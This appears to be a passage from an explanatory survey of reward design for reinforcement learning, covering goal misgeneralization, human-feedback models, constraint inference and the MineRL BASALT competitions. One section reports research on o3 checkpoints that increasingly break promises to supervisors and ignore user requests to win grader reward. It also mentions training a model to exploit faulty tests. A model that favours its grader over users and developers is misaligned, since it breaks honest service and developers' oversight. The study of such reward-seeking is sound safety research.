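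In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Goal-conditioned agents get much of this variation automatically, since a character trained on targets all over the map can't succeed by always going east. But the variation protects only against relying on cues that vary. If every training target was on grass and marked with a flag, the designer still doesn't know how the character will respond to a flag on bare rock.

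### Goals in ordinary language

When the agent's goal g is an instruction such as "bring me the clean cup", it can express goals that are awkward to write as coordinates. It can also specify how to reach them, as in "without crossing the lava". But the designer loses the simple test for success, since no line of code checks whether the cup is clean. Hindsight replay also needs a way to describe what the robot did instead in a failed run. If that description is wrong, the robot learns that its movements achieve something they don't.

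People or other models have to fill this gap. The vision model in the BIRD study was least accurate on the best policies. Labels from a person, as in Amin and colleagues' robot experiments, are harder to collect in large numbers.

The robot may also ignore the instruction, as some large policies trained by imitation do. Ordinary tests can miss this. If a cup on the table always comes with the instruction to put it in the sink, a robot that ignores language will still pass. To detect the problem, the designer has to test different instructions in the same scene. With two per scene, a robot that ignores language can get at most half of them right.

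### What do trained language models pursue?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses a similar comparison to test whether language models pursue what their developers want or what earns reward from the *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers. When the two agree, the model's behaviour can't show which it is following, just as a coin at the end of the level can't show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

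The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but the model might have disbelieved them or recognised that it was being tested.

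Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A model that followed the leadership would break the promise more often when the leadership wanted the task finished. The results went the other way:

| Version of the model | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
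| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It is more informative than either rate alone because documents about honesty probably make a model more honest however they describe the grader. On 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless choices such as quotation mark style, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend varied from test to test.

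In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training to exploit faulty tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points. These results don't show how the released o3 behaves, because the versions studied had no safety training. They also don't show why a model follows the grader, which it could do for approval or as a means to something else.

Some versions of o3 were open about putting the grader ahead of the user. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the user asked for an odd number, but data included with the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request and chose an even number.

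Moving the coin fixed the CoinRun agent's behaviour because the reward moved with it, so running to the end no longer reliably earned the reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that the same fix may fail here. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward, and acts accordingly, earns full reward in every training episode, however varied the episodes are. Where the grader's judgement differs from the developers' intentions, training favours the model that follows the grader.

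## How do the methods compare on the same task, and how are they combined?

In the map from the first worked example, the short route takes four steps and touches lava on the second step, the detour takes six, and γ is 0.9. The designer wants the character to take the detour. A later map in the game has the same short route, but its detour takes eight steps.

With a *hand-written reward* of +10 for the target and −2 for lava, the detour is worth 5.90 on the first map and the short route is worth 5.49. On the second map the detour is worth only 4.78, so the best policy crosses the lava.

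With *demonstrations*, a player records 50 detours on the first map. A character trained to imitate them takes the detour too, but its moves on the second map depend on how its network happens to generalise.

With an *auxiliary task*, the character earns +10 for the target and also learns to predict whether its next step will land on lava. This may speed up learning, but the prediction doesn't change the reward, so the best policy takes the short route on both maps.

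With a *constraint*, the character earns +10 for reaching the target and may spend at most 1% of its steps in lava. If it trains on both maps with a separate limit for each, the best policy takes the detour almost every time.

With a *goal*, the character receives the target's location and loses 1 point per step until it arrives. It crosses the lava on both maps because that route is quicker. But the designer can send it to other places without retraining it.

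Only the constraint works on both maps, but the example suits it unusually well, because a program can easily detect lava and the designer knows how much is acceptable. More generally, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | The designer supplies | What theory guarantees | Extra training cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | A number for every event that matters | The best policy has the highest return, whether or not that is what the designer wanted | A full run for each attempt at the weights | A wrong weight or a loophole |
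| Demonstrations, cloned | Recordings by someone who can do the task | With enough data and discrete actions, a return close to the player's, if the network can represent the player's policy | Little, since the agent needn't practise | Mistakes in states the player never visited |
| Auxiliary prediction | A reward, something to predict and a weight | The best policy stays the same if the network is large enough | Extra computation at each update, often repaid by faster learning | The prediction crowds out the main task |
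| Constraints | A reward, plus a detector and a limit for each requirement | The best feasible policy meets the limits on average, but not in every episode | Longer training while the multipliers settle | Limits that are too strict, or a detector that misses violations |
| Goal | A test for success and a range of goals to practise | The best policy reaches the goal, by any route | Practice on many goals | Harmful shortcuts, or pursuit of the wrong goal |

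### Treating human input as evidence

A designer who uses several kinds of input needs a way to add them up. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating each input as a choice that a person made because it served the reward they had in mind. To interpret a choice, the agent needs to know the *choice set*, meaning the options the person had, and a *grounding*, which turns each option into behaviour that the agent can evaluate. The probability that the person picks option c follows the maximum-entropy model, applied to the choice set:

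P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

where R(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. The number β measures how reliably the person picks good options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option.

For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory the person could have shown, and for a comparison, it is the two clips on the screen. When someone switches a robot off, the choice set is letting it continue its planned motion or making it stand still from that moment on.

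A hand-written reward also fits the scheme. The designer could have written other rewards, and each would have produced some behaviour on the maps used for testing. A lava penalty of 2 is therefore evidence that a penalty of about 2 worked on those maps, and the agent can remain unsure about other maps. But an auxiliary prediction that the designer adds only to speed up learning does not fit the scheme, because it is not evidence of what the designer wants.

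Suppose the agent knows that the target is worth +10 and thinks the lava penalty is equally likely to be 1 or 3. With β at 1, the player demonstrates the detour on the first map, where the only alternative is the short route:

| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the short route | 6.39 | 4.59 |
| Return of the detour | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| Probability of choosing the detour | 0.381 | 0.788 |

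By Bayes' rule, the probability that the penalty is 3 rises from 0.5 to

0.788 / (0.788 + 0.381) ≈ 0.67

Now for a correction. The character sets off along the short route, and the player nudges it one square north, so that it walks round the lava and arrives in six steps. The player could also have left it alone or nudged it two squares, which would have made the trip eight steps long. The formula gives the one-square nudge a probability of 0.339 if the penalty is 1 and 0.627 if it is 3. The probability of the higher penalty becomes

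(0.674 × 0.627) / (0.674 × 0.627 + 0.326 × 0.339) ≈ 0.79

Grounding a correction is harder for a robot arm, because a push changes the arm's position at only one moment. Jeon and colleagues smoothly bend the rest of the planned motion so that it passes through the new position.

### People aren't random in this way

The main objection is that the formula treats people's mistakes as random noise, while real mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose the player takes the detour ten times out of habit. The agent treats these as ten separate decisions, each about twice as likely under the higher penalty, and becomes 99.9% sure that the penalty is 3, even though ten repetitions of a habit contain hardly more evidence than one.

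Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call such models too simplistic and argue that a model of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the Boltzmann formula can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from behaviour alone. The paper proposes a model that allows for systematic mistakes and that predicted human behaviour better in its experiments.

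The agent can also be wrong about the choice set. Suppose a locked door blocked the detour, so the player had to take the short route. If the agent doesn't know about the door, it takes a recording of that route as a sign that the player hardly minds lava, and its belief in the higher penalty falls from 50% to 25%. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such errors and finds that some kinds neither help nor harm on average.

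In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that overestimating β did far more damage than underestimating it. If a person always picks the best option, the true reward fits their choices as well as any other reward at every β. But after a mistake, the true reward becomes exponentially less likely as β rises, so a designer who has to guess β is safer choosing a low value.

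It's better to measure β on tasks where the person's goal is known. In simulations, fitting β this way helped with shortsighted people but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In a study with seven people and deliberately slippery controls, fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly.

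### Which kind of feedback works best?

Jeon and colleagues let an agent on small grid maps choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were more useful at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on how reliable people are. For unreliable people, comparisons were more informative even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A careless demonstrator can make many kinds of mistakes that reveal little, but the agent can choose the two clips in a comparison so that the answer is informative.

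Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a broader comparison on ten simulated tasks in walking, swimming, object manipulation and driving. They trained reward models on 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which score a whole cluster of similar situations
- comparisons between such clusters

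Agents then trained on each reward model. The two kinds of feedback about clusters generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. On three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced agents that matched the expert, but on other tasks the results were much worse than with the true reward.

These rankings are weak evidence about which method suits a human teacher. A program produced all the feedback from the true reward, and each description included the average true reward of its cluster, which nearly gives the agent the answer. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions are hard to collect from people. Each method received the same number of pieces of feedback, but 10,000 demonstrations of up to 50 steps would take a person far more work than 10,000 ratings.

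A learned reward's correlation with the true reward can be a poor guide to how well it trains agents. On the humanoid, reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward still trained agents to nearly expert level, while on a four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the agents were mediocre.

Metz and colleagues also averaged the six reward models. The average matched the best single model on one running robot, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than a typical single model, and sometimes did worse. Averaging is crude because the models may use different scales, so one can dominate the average.

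In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) instead fit one reward function to all the feedback at once. As in Jeon and colleagues' framework, each kind of feedback has its own formula for how likely it is under a given reward. They used demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and *stops*, where a supervisor becomes more likely to halt the agent as its mistakes accumulate. The designer doesn't have to choose weights for the different kinds of feedback, though the formulas still contain assumptions about how noisy people's feedback is.

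Using all four kinds gave the best or nearly the best result in four of six environments, and fitting them jointly clearly beat averaging separate models. However, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 on a simulated lunar lander, on a scale where an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

Combining several kinds of feedback also increased the total amount, so Baur and colleagues repeated the test with the total held fixed. On the continuous-control tasks, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind. On the grid maps, using only one informative kind was often better than combining several.

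They then made the simulated people less reliable than the model assumed. With faulty comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance on two grid maps, while a method that relied on the faulty input alone could lose 90%. With faulty demonstrations, the combined method kept only 38% to 50%. A designer who combines several inputs should therefore check the demonstrations most carefully.

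None of these experiments includes constraints, auxiliary tasks or goal-conditioned policies, and none measures how many hours of human work each method takes. Roy and colleagues compared constraints with hand-weighted rewards, but not with demonstrations or preferences. In a fairer test, groups of designers would each use a different method on the same task for the same number of hours.

### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

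The MineRL BASALT competitions were closer to such a test, because teams could use any method on the same four Minecraft tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first competition. Agents had to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen up a pair of animals and build a house in the style of a village. Teams received no reward function, only a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it. Human judges then chose the better attempt from pairs of videos.

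The three best teams had similar overall scores but used different methods, and each did best on a different task. The winners used imitation learning for movement, trained a scene-recognition network on about 82,000 labelled images, and scripted much of the rest by hand. The second-place team used only imitation learning.

The third team combined imitation with a reward model trained on comparisons. A program made the comparisons, always ranking human clips above the agent's and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these rankings with over 80% accuracy, but it had probably learned to distinguish human clips from the agent's without learning much about waterfalls. It didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the version trained by imitation.

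In the 2022 competition, teams started with a model that could already move around Minecraft. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the scores, some of which appear here:

| Entry | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | Playing the game | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | Scripts, object detectors and a fine-tuned model for movement | 0.73 |
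| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward learned from human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward learned from comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

The two teams that added a learned reward scored slightly below plain cloning. This doesn't rule out learned rewards helping, because each team had at most four days of computing on one graphics card and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. KABasalt also had to spend much of its effort getting incompatible software to work together. But a designer with a similar budget could learn from the winner, which wrote code for whatever people could describe precisely and used learning for the rest.

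*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) released over 3,000 of the judges' comparisons so that other researchers could test new agents against the old ones. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) reused the 2022 maps but replaced the judges with fixed tests. For example, an agent passes the waterfall test if it places the water and is facing it when the episode ends. This makes results easier to compare, but the test doesn't measure how scenic the waterfall is.

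### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

A designer may know that the character should reach the target but be unable to list everything it should avoid. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the reward is known and looks for prohibitions that would explain why the player didn't earn more of it.

Suppose the first map has a second six-step detour, to the south, and the only reward is +10 for reaching the target. Under the maximum-entropy model, the player crosses the lava about two thirds of the time and takes each detour about one sixth of the time. In five recordings, the player always goes north. Forbidding lava removes the short route and raises the probability of going north from one sixth to one half, which makes the five recordings about 240 times as likely. The algorithm adds whichever prohibition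 increases this likelihood most, then repeats the process.

Adding the next constraint would be a mistake here. Forbidding the southern detour makes the recordings another 32 times as likely, but the player may have nothing against that route. Without a limit on adding constraints, the algorithm would ban everything the player happened not to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that weighs the gain in likelihood against the number of constraints. Knowing the reward also matters, because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same recordings, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. Inferring rewards involves the same ambiguity, which is limited here by assuming that the reward is known.

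Scobee and Sastry tested their method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. The method adds one prohibition at a time, which becomes slow on large problems. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on their formulation by learning a function that estimates whether each action is allowed in each state. Training alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraints and adjusting those constraints, until the policy behaves like the expert. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) continues this line of work and still draws on the maximum-entropy model.

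An algorithm can use recordings of several tasks to learn which prohibitions are real. If the player takes the southern path when the target is in the south, the algorithm can't forbid that path, but it can still forbid the lava, which nobody crosses on any task. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. It works only if the tasks are varied enough to give the player a reason to go everywhere that is allowed.

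### Demonstrations as goals

A recording can also supply a series of goals. *D-Shape* (2022) gives the policy a state from the demonstration as its current goal and uses potential-based shaping to reward it for getting closer. On the lava map, the character would receive the player's next square as its goal at each step and get a small extra reward for moving towards it.

An imitation loss can keep the character on a poor demonstrator's route, but potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. With +10 for the target, a six-step route is still better than an eight-step one by 5.90 − 4.78 = 1.12, however closely the eight-step route follows the recording. In grid worlds with sparse rewards, *D-Shape* learned faster than reinforcement learning alone and still found the best policy from poor demonstrations. Robot tasks are harder than grid worlds, and measuring how close a robot is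 to a demonstrated state may be difficult.

### Should constraints be the default?

Roy concludes in the thesis that no method suits every task, and that designers should combine methods and use constraints as the default way to specify a reward. The choice depends on the task and the available data. Demonstrations and auxiliary tasks mainly speed up learning, while constraints and goals give designers more control over the result.

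The experiments support the claim that no method is always best. The leading methods varied by task in BASALT, as did the best kind of feedback in the work of Metz, Baur and their colleagues.

Combining methods does not always help. Joint inference worked well for Baur and colleagues, but averaging reward models sometimes failed, and splitting a small budget could hurt. Two BASALT teams saw no visible improvement from adding a learned reward. Combinations seem to work best when each part serves a distinct purpose. In *D-Shape*, for example, the demonstration guides exploration and the reward determines the best policy.

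Roy and colleagues argue that thresholds are more intuitive than weights, and that designers lose nothing by starting with a constrained problem, because without any constraints it is an ordinary one. They accept that training takes longer but expect designers to save more time by not repeatedly redesigning the reward. The Arena results support this for requirements such as those on lava and energy, but they didn't measure the designers' time.

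The BASALT tasks show a bigger limitation of constraints, which is that they need a detector, and it is hard to write a program that checks whether a house matches its village. A learned detector could do this, but it would need human examples and could be fooled like any other learned reward. Constraints are therefore a sensible default when a program can reliably detect the behaviour and the designer knows how much of it is acceptable. Otherwise, demonstrations or human comparisons are a better place to start.

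Roy also points out that engineers can usually change the environment as well as the reward, for example by removing harmful actions. If the designer never wants the character to enter lava, the simplest solution may be to block any move into it.
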